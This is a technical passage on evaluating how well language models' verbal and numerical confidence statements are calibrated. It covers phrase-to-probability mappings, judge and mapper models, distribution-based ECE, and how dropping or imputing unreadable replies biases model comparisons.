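Tian and colleagues compared this method with the survey table, using the same phrases from the same models. They split each set of questions into five parts, calculated the values from four parts, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The table shows the resulting ECE, which they calculated using squared gaps.

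| Model | TriviaQA, survey | TriviaQA, measured | SciQ, survey | SciQ, measured | TruthfulQA, survey | TruthfulQA, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.166 | 0.064 | 0.306 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.148 | 0.028 | 0.241 | 0.082 |
| Claude 1 | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.253 | 0.089 | 0.443 | 0.139 |
| Claude 2 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.238 | 0.049 | 0.381 | 0.099 |
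| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.019 | 0.376 | 0.047 |

Changing the table that converts phrases to numbers cut GPT-4's calibration error on TruthfulQA by about two thirds, from 0.241 to 0.082, using the same replies. On TriviaQA, the error went from 0.051 to 0.056. There was little to correct there because the survey values already suited GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary trivia. GPT-4 chose weaker phrases on TruthfulQA, but they were still too strong for how often it was wrong.

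Applying one adjustment to all the values can produce much of the improvement. When Tian and colleagues kept the survey values and adjusted them with a single fitted exponent, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ fell from 0.148 to 0.024, slightly lower than with a separate value for each phrase. On TruthfulQA, the ECE after the same adjustment was still 0.151. Fitting one exponent takes far fewer graded answers than fitting a value for each phrase, so it makes sense to try it first. Any comparison with numerical confidence should apply a similar correction to the numbers. When GPT-4 gave a single guess with a numerical confidence, this correction reduced its ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.350 to 0.156.

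The measured values made the ranking of answers slightly worse in 13 of the 15 cases. Tian and colleagues assessed the ranking by calculating a model's accuracy on only its most confident answers, averaged over every possible cutoff. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the score fell from 0.651 to 0.632. This average depends on the order of the phrases, so the measured values must have changed the order of some phrases or created ties, probably because of chance results for rare phrases.

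Their rule for rare phrases offered little protection against this. It used the survey value for any phrase that appeared in less than 1/*N* of the *N* graded questions. Taken literally, this covers only phrases that never appeared at all, so a phrase that appeared once would get a value of 0 or 1. A safer rule mixes the two sources:

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{right answers} + k\,s}{\text{all answers} + k}$$

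Here *s* is the survey value and *k* is the number of graded answers it should count for. With *s* = 0.9 and *k* = 10, a phrase that appeared once, in a wrong answer, gets 0.82 instead of 0. A phrase that appeared 200 times and was right 120 times gets 0.61, close to its measured accuracy of 0.60.

VOCAL, the method that Duan and colleagues used to fit values to GPT-4o's phrases, has another solution for rare phrases. It chooses values by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply for confident errors. If every answer contains one phrase, and a phrase with value *c* is right in *k* of *n* answers, its penalty is

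$$-k \log c - (n-k)\log(1-c)$$

The penalty is smallest at *c* = *k*/*n*, so in this simple case the method gives the same result as counting. VOCAL differs from counting in that it averages the values of the phrases when an answer contains several, and it moves the values of phrases with similar meanings closer together. If "virtually certain" appears only twice, answers containing "almost certain" can then help estimate its value. This works only if the similarity measure rates "likely" and "unlikely" as very different, even though they appear in much the same sentences.

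### Why fitting and testing need different answers

In the example with 100 answers, values of 0.75 and 0.50 gave an ECE of zero. That result was guaranteed because each phrase's value was its accuracy on those same answers, and ECE compared the value with that accuracy.

If a researcher sets the phrases' values using the same graded answers that are used to score the model, the scores can be perfect even when the phrases contain no information. Suppose a model attaches a different, randomly chosen phrase to each of its 100 answers. The researcher gives a phrase the value 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. ECE is then 0 and AUROC is 1. AUROC normally doesn't change when phrases get different numbers in the same order, but here the researcher used the grades to decide the order.

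To avoid this, the researcher has to set the values on some answers and test them on others. Suppose the 100 answers divide as follows:

| | "Very confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers used to set the values | 24 of 30 right (0.80) | 9 of 20 right (0.45) |
| Answers used to test them | 21 of 30 right (0.70) | 11 of 20 right (0.55) |

Both values are now off by 0.10 on the test answers, so the ECE is 0.10 instead of zero. With 20 or 30 answers per phrase, differences this large between two halves are common even if the phrase's true accuracy is the same in both, so this result doesn't prove that the phrases are unstable. Measuring an ECE of a few percentage points takes several hundred answers for each common phrase.

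The data have to be split by question, with all replies to a question in the same half. If a model answers each question ten times and those replies are spread across both halves, the values assigned to the phrases will partly reflect whether the model knew the answers to those particular questions. The test will then no longer show how the values would perform on new questions.

### A judge model

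A judge model can score any reply, whereas a table covers only the phrases listed in it and ignores the rest of the sentence. Tao and colleagues used a judge model in their evaluation of 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Each model explained its reasoning, hedged if it was uncertain, gave its answer and stated a percentage. The researchers then deleted the percentage and asked Llama 4 Maverick to rate from 0 to 1 how certain the rest of the reply sounded.

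The judge's prompt gave it a scale through four scored examples about an episode of a television series. An answer with "I think" got 0.8, and a refusal to answer got 0. An answer that admitted to being unsure and also contained "I think" and "may" got 0.6, while an answer that named two possible episodes without hedging got 0.5. These scores reflect both the strength of the wording and how specific the answer is. Another researcher's examples could lead to different scores.

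On average, the judge's scores outperformed both numerical confidence and token probabilities by about 10% in ECE and AUROC. But the results differed greatly between strong and weak models, as this selection shows.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, numerical | ECE, judge | AUROC, numerical | AUROC, judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 84.6% | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
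| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 0.234 | 0.230 | 0.718 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 0.361 | 0.334 | 0.599 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 0.782 | 0.298 | 0.513 | 0.754 |

For the three most accurate models in the table, the judge's scores are about as good as the models' own numbers or worse, but for the smallest they are far better. A model with a billion parameters is unlikely to hedge more skilfully than DeepSeek Reasoner. The difference arises partly because the judge tends to give low scores to replies that ignored the instructions.

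The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, may also have recognized mistakes, since it was given the question and the explanation and could answer 78.7% of these questions correctly. The prompt told it to go by the reply alone, but judge models often use their own knowledge anyway. Recognizing mistakes would help the judge most with the weakest models, whose errors are the easiest to spot.

Tao and colleagues checked the judge by repeating the experiment by Belem and colleagues with 13 hedging expressions and 20 uncheckable statements. The judge's scores followed the expected order, from "almost certain" down to "highly unlikely". Because the judge couldn't know whether the statements were true, the check couldn't have shown whether such knowledge interferes with its scores. They acknowledge that they tested the judge only on a small scale and that its reliability on other tasks is unclear.

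### A mapper trained on human ratings

Some of the same researchers later built a faster replacement for the judge. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, to predict how confident a sentence would sound to people. This "mapper" runs on a local machine and processed the replies to a whole question set in 1.3 seconds, compared with 11 minutes for GPT-5. A model this small also stores few facts, so it probably can't give answers higher scores for being correct, as a large judge can.

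To get the ratings, the researchers had four large models write answers at five intended levels of confidence, from complete uncertainty to high confidence. They selected 10,000 of these sentences, and five paid online workers rated each one from 0 to 100. To remove unreliable ratings, they calculated the average and standard deviation for each level among workers who had consistently followed the instructions, then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from that average. They kept a sentence for the test set only if at least three of its five ratings remained.

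The table shows how far several methods' estimates were from the average ratings on the test set. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error that the researchers report.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 50.7 | 7.1 |
| Mapper trained on the five intended levels | 85.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5, asked directly for a score | 183.2 | 13.5 |
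| GPT-5, with a longer prompt from earlier work | 278.4 | 16.7 |

The mapper's error of 7 points is smaller than the typical difference between people's ratings of a single phrase, but it was measured after the filter had removed most of the disagreement. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings survived, about a quarter, whereas a range of one standard deviation around the average would normally include about two thirds. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, such as those who gave 100 to a refusal. Others may have come from careful people who read the sentence differently, and a filter based on distance from the average can't separate the two groups. The mapper therefore predicts the ratings of people who agree with the majority.

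The comparison with GPT-5 also favours the mapper, which was trained on ratings that had passed the same filter. GPT-5 had no examples of how these workers used the scale. A fairer test would give it a few dozen rated sentences as examples.

Only 64 of the 1,622 sentences in the test set expressed high confidence, as "very confident" does, while 988 expressed moderate confidence. Language models use strong phrases very often, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy in the part of the scale where most of their replies would be.

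The researchers then used the mapper to compare phrases with numerical confidence in current models. Instructing GPT-5 mini to hedge when uncertain reduced the ECE of its phrases on SimpleQA from 0.484 to 0.342, but the ECE of its numerical confidence was lower still, at 0.289. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the hedged answers had a lower ECE than the numbers (0.211 compared with 0.322), but the numbers had a much higher AUROC (0.739 compared with 0.602). The AUROC result is more reliable evidence, because it wouldn't change if the mapper's scores were all too high or too low by the same amount.

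### A distribution for each phrase

All the methods so far assign one number to each phrase or sentence, which leaves out how vague the phrase is. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) instead represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities from 0 to 1. They fit the distributions to surveys, including one in which radiologists rated phrases from medical reports.

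They use beta distributions, a family of curves with two parameters:

$$f(p) \propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The average of a beta distribution is α / (α + β), and the curve becomes narrower as α + β grows. "Maybe" could be represented by Beta(2, 2), which peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. A beta distribution can't have one peak near zero and another at 0.5, so it can't represent both common readings of "possible".

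ECE needs a small change to work with distributions. Normally, each answer goes into one bin. Here, each answer is divided among the bins in proportion to its phrase's distribution. Let $q_{im}$ be the probability that the phrase in answer *i* stands for a value in bin *m*, and $\bar{s}_{im}$ the average of the values in that bin. Then

$$\text{acc}_m = \frac{\sum_i q_{im}\, r_i}{\sum_i q_{im}}, \qquad \text{conf}_m = \frac{\sum_i q_{im}\, \bar{s}_{im}}{\sum_i q_{im}}$$

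and the weight of the bin is the sum of its $q_{im}$ divided by the number of answers. If every distribution is a single point, this is the ordinary ECE.

In the example with 100 answers, suppose "very confident" means 0.9 with probability 50%, 0.7 with 25% and 0.5 with 25%. Suppose "somewhat confident" means 0.7 with probability 25%, 0.5 with 50% and 0.3 with 25%. The averages are 0.75 and 0.50, which equal the accuracies of the answers given with each phrase.

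| Value | Share of the 60 "very confident" answers | Share of the 40 "somewhat confident" answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0 | 22.5 | 0.75 | 0.045 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 10 | 16.25 | 0.65 | 0.0125 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 21.25 | 0.61 | 0.0375 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.115. It would be zero if only the averages were used, but the formula also counts a phrase's vagueness as error. For example, suppose a model wrote "maybe" after every answer and was right exactly half the time. If "maybe" were represented as Beta(2, 2), the ECE would be 0.19, which is the average distance between a value from that distribution and 0.5.

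Whether this is reasonable depends on what the distribution describes. If it describes how different readers interpret "maybe", the error is real, since a reader who takes it to mean 80% will trust the answers too much and one who takes it to mean 20% will trust them too little. If it describes the range of probabilities for which the speaker would use the phrase, the calculation assumes that answers are as likely to be right at low values in that range as at high ones. That may be unfair to a speaker who says "maybe" at both 40% and 60% and is right more often at 60%. Wang and colleagues give both kinds of variation as reasons for their method, but a single curve can't separate them.

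Their correction for miscalibration replaces some phrases with others and keeps the distributions the same. For instance, it might advise a radiologist to replace 30% of uses of "likely" with "maybe". The method calculates how much each possible replacement would change the ECE and searches for the best combination, with a penalty for changing how often each phrase appears. A person can follow this advice more easily than an instruction to lower every probability by a formula.

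However, the advice doesn't specify which uses to replace. Suppose readers take "very confident" as 0.95 and "somewhat confident" as 0.60, and the model in the example changes 20 randomly chosen "very confident" answers to "somewhat confident". If 15 of the 20 are right, as expected, ECE improves from 0.16 to 0.09. But AUROC worsens from 0.632 to 0.588, because the change moves answers from the more accurate group into the less accurate one.

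### From a number back to a phrase

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, combine distributions with whole-sentence ratings, and then rewrite each answer so that its wording conveys a better calibrated level of confidence. Three small language models stand in for readers. Each rates an answer three times, and the researchers fit a beta distribution to the nine scores. For scores with average *m* and variance *v*, the parameters are

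$$\alpha = m\kappa, \qquad \beta = (1-m)\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1$$

An average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give Beta(12, 3). If the standard deviation is 0.2, the result is the much wider Beta(2.4, 0.6).

The next step corrects the average by using graded answers. The researchers fit two numbers, *w* and *b*, in the formula

$$m' = \sigma\big(w \cdot \operatorname{logit}(m) + b\big)$$

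where logit(*m*) is the logarithm of *m* / (1 − *m*) and σ reverses that operation. If readers took the two phrases in the 100-answer example to mean 0.95 and 0.60, the fit would give *w* = 0.43 and *b* = −0.18, and the corrected averages would be 0.75 and 0.50. The parameter κ, which determines the width, stays the same, because grades don't show how much readers ought to disagree.

To put the corrected value into words, the system searches a list of hedging expressions that the same three models have already rated. It picks the five whose distributions are closest to the target, and another language model rewrites the answer using these expressions. An answer that began with "I'm very confident" might now begin with "I'm fairly sure".

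Yeh and colleagues tested this with five open-weight models. When they fitted the correction on part of a question set and tested it on the rest, the expected calibration error of the rewritten answers was 38% lower on MMLU, 43% lower on a reading test and 40% lower on TruthfulQA. The reduction was 45% to 59% when the target confidence came from agreement among 20 sampled answers instead of the original wording. A correction fitted on a different question set still reduced the error, but in one case by only 12%.

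These results show that the rewritten answers suit the three models that rated them. Those models also rated the hedging expressions, so any peculiarity in how they read a phrase affects both the rewriting and the test. The researchers checked the models' ratings against human ratings collected by Tao, Yeh and colleagues, which leave out most of the disagreement between people. Language models also tend to vary less than people in how they interpret a phrase, so the fitted distributions are probably too narrow. A direct test would be to show people the original and rewritten answers, ask them how likely each is to be right, and compare their estimates with the grades.

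## How many replies can be dropped before a comparison becomes unreliable

Some replies usually yield no usable confidence value, whatever method a researcher uses to read them, and the simplest option is to drop them. How many a study can drop and still compare models reliably depends on how much the dropped replies differ from the rest and on how far apart the models' scores are. If a researcher knows nothing about the dropped replies, a lead of 0.05 in accuracy or Brier score is certain only when fewer than about 5% of each model's replies were dropped.

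Dropping replies does little harm when the missing ones resemble the rest. If a server fault deletes every tenth reply, the averages become slightly less precise but aren't biased. Unreadable replies, however, usually differ from the readable ones. A model may write "somewhat confident" instead of a number because it is unsure, or reach the token limit because the question is hard. In both cases, too many of the remaining replies come from questions the model found easy.

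### The bias in an average

Suppose a share *m* of the replies is missing. The average score over all replies combines the averages of the two groups:

$$\bar{x}_{\text{all}} = (1-m)\,\bar{x}_{\text{kept}} + m\,\bar{x}_{\text{dropped}}$$

Subtracting this from the average of the kept replies gives the bias:

$$\bar{x}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{x}_{\text{all}} = m\,(\bar{x}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{x}_{\text{dropped}})$$

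If 15% of the replies are dropped, and the model is right in 80% of the kept replies and 60% of the dropped ones, the kept replies overstate its accuracy by 0.15 × 0.20, or 3 percentage points. A drop rate of 30% would cause the same bias if accuracy differed by only 10 points between the two groups. Asking more questions doesn't reduce the bias, because it changes neither the drop rate nor the difference in accuracy.

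If only the confidence value is unusable, a grader can still mark the answer, so the reply can still count toward accuracy. Ibrahim and Zaki kept such replies in their accuracy scores when DeepSeek V3.2 gave negative confidence values. The bias from dropping replies then affects only scores that require a confidence value, such as the Brier score.

### When a ranking is certain

Suppose models A and B have each lost a share *m* of their replies, and A leads by *d* on the kept replies. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the average scores of the missing replies, A's lead over all replies is

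$$(1-m)\,d + m\,(D_A - D_B)$$

In the worst case for A, all its missing replies score 0 and all of B's score 1. The lead is then $(1-m)d - m$, which is positive only if

$$m < \frac{d}{1+d}$$

The limit is 4.8% for a lead of 0.05 and 16.7% for a lead of 0.20. The limits are the same for the Brier score, where lower is better.

The worst case is extreme, and a researcher may have grounds for ruling it out. If kept and dropped replies differ by at most *k* within each model, A's average can be too high by at most *mk* and B's too low by at most *mk*. The ranking is then certain if

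$$m < \frac{d}{2k}$$

A lead of 0.05 holds at drop rates up to 12.5% if *k* = 0.20, and up to 25% if *k* = 0.10. The value of *k* needs evidence, and one way to get it is to repeat a random sample of the questions that got unreadable replies, using a clearer prompt, and score the new replies. The new prompt may itself change the confidence, though.

These limits account only for missing replies. With 500 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a lead of 0.05 could be partly due to chance even if no replies were missing.

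### Why ECE and AUROC tolerate fewer losses

A missing reply can raise ECE by adding to the gap in its bin, or lower it by cancelling part of the gap. If a fraction *m* of replies is missing and the bins are fixed, the ECE of all replies is within *m* of $(1-m)$ times the ECE of the kept ones. In the worst case, the better model's ECE is *m* above that scaled value and the other model's is *m* below, so the lead shrinks from $d$ to $(1-m)d - 2m$. The ranking is certain if *m* is below $d/(2+d)$, about half the limit for an average.

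AUROC compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and a pair is lost if either answer has no readable confidence value. If 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones lack a value, 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the pairs remain and 19% are lost. The last column of the table comes from using the share of lost pairs in place of *m* in the first limit. It assumes that right and wrong answers are dropped at the same rate.

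| Lead on the kept replies | Highest drop rate, accuracy or Brier score | Highest drop rate, ECE | Highest drop rate, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.10 | 9.1% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.20 | 16.7% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.30 | 23.1% | 13.0% | 12.3% |

The overall drop rate can greatly understate the loss for a very accurate model. Suppose a model gets 485 of 500 questions right, and five of its 15 wrong replies are unreadable. The drop rate is only 1%, but dropping those replies removes a third of the wrong answers and therefore a third of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

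One advantage of AUROC is that it depends on the confidence values among right answers and among wrong answers, but not on how many there are of each. If a model loses a random 20% of its right answers and a random 5% of its wrong ones, its AUROC has no systematic error. ECE and the Brier score would still shift, because the remaining replies would contain too large a share of wrong answers.

Some researchers calculate AUROC for each question from many sampled answers, then average the results across questions. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) does this for several confidence signals, including stated confidence from 0 to 100. A question counts only if its samples include at least one right and one wrong answer. If 127 samples are right and one is wrong, the question could drop out of the average if the wrong reply is unreadable.

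### Cut-offs in published studies

Karmakar and Chatterjee exclude a combination of model, question set and prompt wording from their calibration averages if fewer than 80% of its replies can be parsed, because the parsed replies then no longer represent the rest. That is a good reason to set a minimum, but not a reason to choose 80% in particular. They describe 80% as stricter than excluding only combinations with no parseable replies and looser than requiring 95%.

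Their results for Mistral-7B strongly support applying the minimum to each combination separately. The columns below differ only in the wording of the original question, and the follow-up request for a confidence value was the same in each.

| Question set | Plain instruction | Instruction first | Three worked examples | No instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.2% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 98.8% |
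| MNLI (logical inference) | 4.6% | 34.6% | 94.8% | 100% |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.6% | 36.6% | 86.6% | 99.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 20.6% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 42.4% | 99.6% | 28.6% | 95.2% |

Eight of the 20 combinations have parse rates below the minimum, and an average over all 20 would not show this. No combination has a parse rate between 43% and 86%, so any minimum in that range would exclude the same eight.

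Whether a combination passes is partly luck when its parse rate is close to the 80% minimum. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, Mistral's parse rate on ARC-Challenge with the plain instruction rose to 77.6% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 81.4%). They describe this as crossing the threshold, although it is slightly below it.

They also tested minimums of 70% and 90% on MMLU-Pro. No model's overconfidence, measured as average stated confidence minus accuracy, changed by more than 0.020. This is limited reassurance, because each step removed only one combination, first for Phi-4-mini and then for Llama-3.2-3B. Changing the minimum also adds or removes whole combinations, so it can't show how missing replies differ from readable ones within a combination.

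The main finding, that the five models are overconfident on MMLU-Pro, still holds. Their overconfidence ranged from 0.60 to 0.78. Suppose a model has a value of 0.60 on the 80% of its replies that are readable, and is as underconfident as possible on the other 20%, with a confidence of 0 in answers that are all right. Its overall value would still be 0.8 × 0.60 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. A parse rate of 80% is therefore enough to show that these models are overconfident, but not to rank them by how overconfident they are.

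The exclusions also make it harder to compare asking for confidence as a decimal with asking for it as a percentage. Llama-3.2-3B's overconfidence averaged 0.600 over three wordings of the question when it was asked for a decimal. It was 0.316 when the model was asked for a percentage, but only one of the three wordings kept enough replies to be included. The difference could come from the change in format or from the loss of two wordings. Comparing the formats on the one wording included in both cases would separate these effects.

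Cacioli's looser rule, set in advance, excluded a combination of model and prompt only if more than 30% of its replies were unreadable. The reasoning model in that study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, appears to have had 409 readable confidence values out of 524 (78%), so it would meet Cacioli's rule but not Karmakar and Chatterjee's.

The plan treated unreadable replies as "missing at random", which in statistics means that the chance of losing a value doesn't depend on the value itself once other recorded facts are taken into account. Dropping the replies requires a stronger assumption, that the losses are also unrelated to whether the answer was right. Cacioli checked and found unreadable replies for 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. We would expect the opposite if models mostly failed to give a number when they were unsure, so it isn't safe to guess the direction of the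 bias.

Suppose those rates apply to a model that is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy on the readable replies would be

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.812}{0.60 \times 0.812 + 0.40 \times 0.899} = 0.575$$

The drop rate is 15.3%, about half of what the rule allows, and the measured accuracy is 57.5%. A second model with a true accuracy of 58% and no missing replies would score higher, although its true accuracy is 2 points lower. This calculation assumes that both failure rates apply within a single model. Cacioli doesn't specify which models and prompts the rates combine, so some of the difference between them could arise because the models that failed more often were also right more often.

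Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) used a much stricter rule in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, which studied benchmark answers rather than confidence. They asked 37 models 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and could not read 8.2% of the replies, mainly because of empty outputs and failed requests in a few models. They therefore kept only the 29 models with at least 95% readable answers and dropped the other eight, one of which had no valid replies. They counted the remaining gaps, 0.73% of the data, as wrong answers and argued that so few could introduce little bias.

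Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of replies across their 80 models because they could not extract the answer, the stated number or the judge's score. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, they excluded up to 5,000 of 12,032 replies, or 42%. To justify these exclusions, they drew 50 random subsets of each size from GPT-4.1 mini's replies and found that ECE and AUROC were close to their values on the full set when a subset contained at least half the questions.

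That experiment shows that 6,000 questions are enough if they are chosen at random, because a random subset resembles the rest. It can't justify dropping 5,000 replies that failed for a reason. Tao and colleagues themselves observed that replies that ignored the instructions were often wrong. If Qwen3-0.6B's reported accuracy of 24.8% covers only the readable replies, and the other 5,000 were all wrong, its accuracy on the whole set was 14.5%.

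Uneven loss of replies may also have inflated the accuracy of the reasoning models, which Tao and colleagues say were especially likely to run out of tokens before answering. In their results, Phi-4-mini-reasoning has an accuracy of 80.1%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 79.1%, while the ordinary version of the same small model has 46.0%. Reasoning probably accounts for part of the difference between the two versions. But if Phi-4-mini-reasoning ran out of tokens mostly on hard questions, its accuracy was measured on an easier set than GPT-4.1's.

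A common rule of thumb for clinical trials is that losing fewer than 5% of the patients causes little bias, while losing more than 20% seriously threatens the result. To compare such percentages, we can solve the worst-case formula for *d*, which gives the smallest lead that is certain at a given drop rate, $m/(1-m)$.

| Drop rate | Where it comes from | Smallest certain lead in accuracy or Brier score |
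| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Limit for Sharma and colleagues; lower figure for clinical trials | 0.05 |
| 17% | Average for Tao and colleagues | 0.20 |
| 20% | Limit for Karmakar and Chatterjee; upper figure for clinical trials | 0.25 |
| 30% | Limit for Cacioli | 0.43 |

Competing models or methods often differ by 0.05 or less, so even the strictest of these limits doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A fixed cut-off can remove unusable data, but the acceptable drop rate for a comparison has to be based on the size of the difference.

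### Comparing models only on shared questions

If two models fail to give a readable confidence on different questions, their scores cover different sets of questions, and one set may be easier. A researcher can avoid this by scoring both models only on the questions where both gave a readable confidence. If each model fails on 15% of the questions, this shared set contains between 70% and 85% of them, depending on how much the failures overlap. With ten models that each fail on a random 15%, only about 20% of the questions remain.

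In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about their preferences, using five prompt formats and 15 outcomes, and needed a score in every cell of the resulting table. Only 5.3% of the 3,000 scores were missing, but they were concentrated in three models. Hermes lost 30.4% of its scores, mostly because it reached the token limit, and Claude lost 10.4%. Keeping every prompt format and outcome meant dropping those three models, which left 62.5% of the cells. Hung had decided in advance to name any dropped models and to apply the results only to the rest.

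Using shared questions removes the bias only if failures depend on the question and not on how well the model did. Suppose models A and B each get 45 of 50 easy questions right and 25 of 50 hard ones, so both have a true accuracy of 70%.

In one case, A gives no readable confidence on 30 hard questions, whether or not its answers are right. It gets 55 of the other 70 right, or 78.6%, which looks better than B's 70% on all 100. But B is also expected to get 55 of those 70 right, so the two tie again when compared on the same questions.

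In another case, A fails to give a number only when it is unsure, which happens on 20 hard questions that it got wrong. It got 70 of the other 80 right, or 87.5%. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B got about 10 of the 20 hard questions right and 60 of the 80 shared questions, or 75%. Comparing only the shared questions therefore reduces A's false lead only from 17.5 to 12.5 points.

### Filling in the missing values

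The alternative to dropping a reply is to assign it a confidence value, which statisticians call imputation. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right. It states 90% confidence for 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 70% for 30, of which 15 are right. The other 20 answers have no readable confidence value, and five of them are right.

| Treatment of the 20 replies | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
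| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 0.138 | 0.215 | 0.66 |
| Assign 0% | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.74 |
| Assign the average of the readable values, 82.5% | 0.225 | 0.276 | 0.68 |
| Drop them, but weight the remaining right and wrong answers | 0.219 | 0.266 | 0.66 |

Assigning 0% raises AUROC because it puts 20 answers, mostly wrong ones, below all the others. Any value under 70% would have the same effect, including a default of 50%. If the failures were unrelated to correctness, assigning 0% would do the opposite. With a share *u* of both right and wrong answers unreadable, it changes an AUROC of *A* to

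$$0.5 + (1-u)^2\,(A - 0.5)$$

so an AUROC of 0.75 would fall to 0.70 with 10% unreadable.

The last row reweights the readable answers, which is possible because the researcher has marked all 100 answers as right or wrong. Confidence values are readable for 55 of the 60 right answers and 25 of the 40 wrong ones, so each readable right answer counts as 60/55 and each readable wrong one as 40/25. This restores the true proportion of right answers. It assumes that confidence is distributed the same way in readable and unreadable replies, within the right answers and within the wrong ones. If the model avoids giving numbers when its confidence is low, the corrected ECE and Brier score will make it look worse than it is.

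A more elaborate method, multiple imputation, predicts each missing value from recorded facts such as the question set, the answer's length and its correctness. It fills in the gaps several times with random variation, and the spread of the results is added to the reported uncertainty. This avoids the false precision of filling every gap with the same number, but it also assumes that the recorded facts explain why the values are missing.

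In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared training methods that make models state a confidence, including RLCR, with their own method, CSR, which calculates confidence from agreement among 16 sampled answers. They recorded every unreadable confidence as 0. This affected at most 5.9% of the questions in any test, but they acknowledge that it can still shift RLCR's results.

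RLCR with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA had the highest rate of replies with no readable confidence value, at 59 of 1,000. The reported ECE was 0.094 for RLCR and 0.067 for CSR. If the 59 answers were right as often as the model's answers overall (64.9%), and no others fell into the same bin, they contributed 0.059 × 0.649, or 0.038, to RLCR's ECE. Without them it would be 0.060, slightly better than CSR's. If all 59 were wrong, the confidence of 0 assigned to them was correct, and dropping them would raise RLCR's ECE to 0.100. The ranking on this test therefore depends on how many of those 59 answers were right, which can't be determined from the ECE alone.

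Yu and colleagues also count a response such as "I don't know" as wrong, which can change which of two methods ranks as more accurate. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, a Mistral model trained with a method called Rewarding Doubt declined to answer 34.5% of the time and had an accuracy of 24.6%. With RLCR, the model declined 4.2% of the time and had an accuracy of 30.4%. When only answered questions are counted, Rewarding Doubt is more accurate, at 37.6% compared with 31.7% for RLCR. Accuracy on all questions measures how often a user gets a correct answer, while accuracy on answered questions measures how far the user can trust an answer when the model gives one, though the questions it answers may be easier.

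Assigning 0% to unreadable confidences is likewise correct for a system that sends those replies to a person for checking. In the example, the AUROC of 0.74 describes that whole system, including the parser, while 0.66 describes the model's stated confidence.

Several studies tried more than one way of handling unreadable replies. Cacioli's main result was that 91.7% of the readable confidence values were 95 or higher, and recoding the unreadable replies raised this to 92.7%. If the recoding counted all of them as 95 or higher, which favours the result, about 12% of the replies were unreadable. Counting them all as below 95 is a harder test, and the share would still be about 81%, far above the 60% that Cacioli had predicted.

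Sharma and colleagues planned a second analysis with all 36 models that had any valid answers. They decided not to count missing answers as wrong in this analysis, because several models had gaps concentrated in particular subjects and would have looked misleadingly weak in them. Their statistical model used only the observed answers. For methods that need a complete table, they filled each gap with the average accuracy on that question, which they note tends to weaken correlations. Filling in a model's missing confidence values with the other models' average would carry a similar risk, because it would make the models look more alike than they are.

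As a check, Hung recovered answers from the first line of truncated replies. The main result, the share of model-specific variation that depended on the prompt format, rose only from 0.876 to 0.879. But the analysis still covered the same five models, so the check provides little evidence about the three missing models.

### What a study should report

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reporting the parse rate for each combination of model, question set and prompt, naming the combinations that a cut-off removed, and keeping the full text of the replies so others can rescore them. They also recommend measuring confidence again with a prompt that uses a different scale and format. To judge a comparison, readers also need the drop rates among right and wrong answers, the number of shared questions, and the result with the missing replies handled in at least one other way.

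Most of this fits in a small table. The figures here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers with readable confidence | 665 of 700 | 676 of 690 |
| Wrong answers with readable confidence | 255 of 300 | 304 of 310 |
| Drop rate | 8% | 2% |
| Brier score, readable replies | 0.180 | 0.210 |
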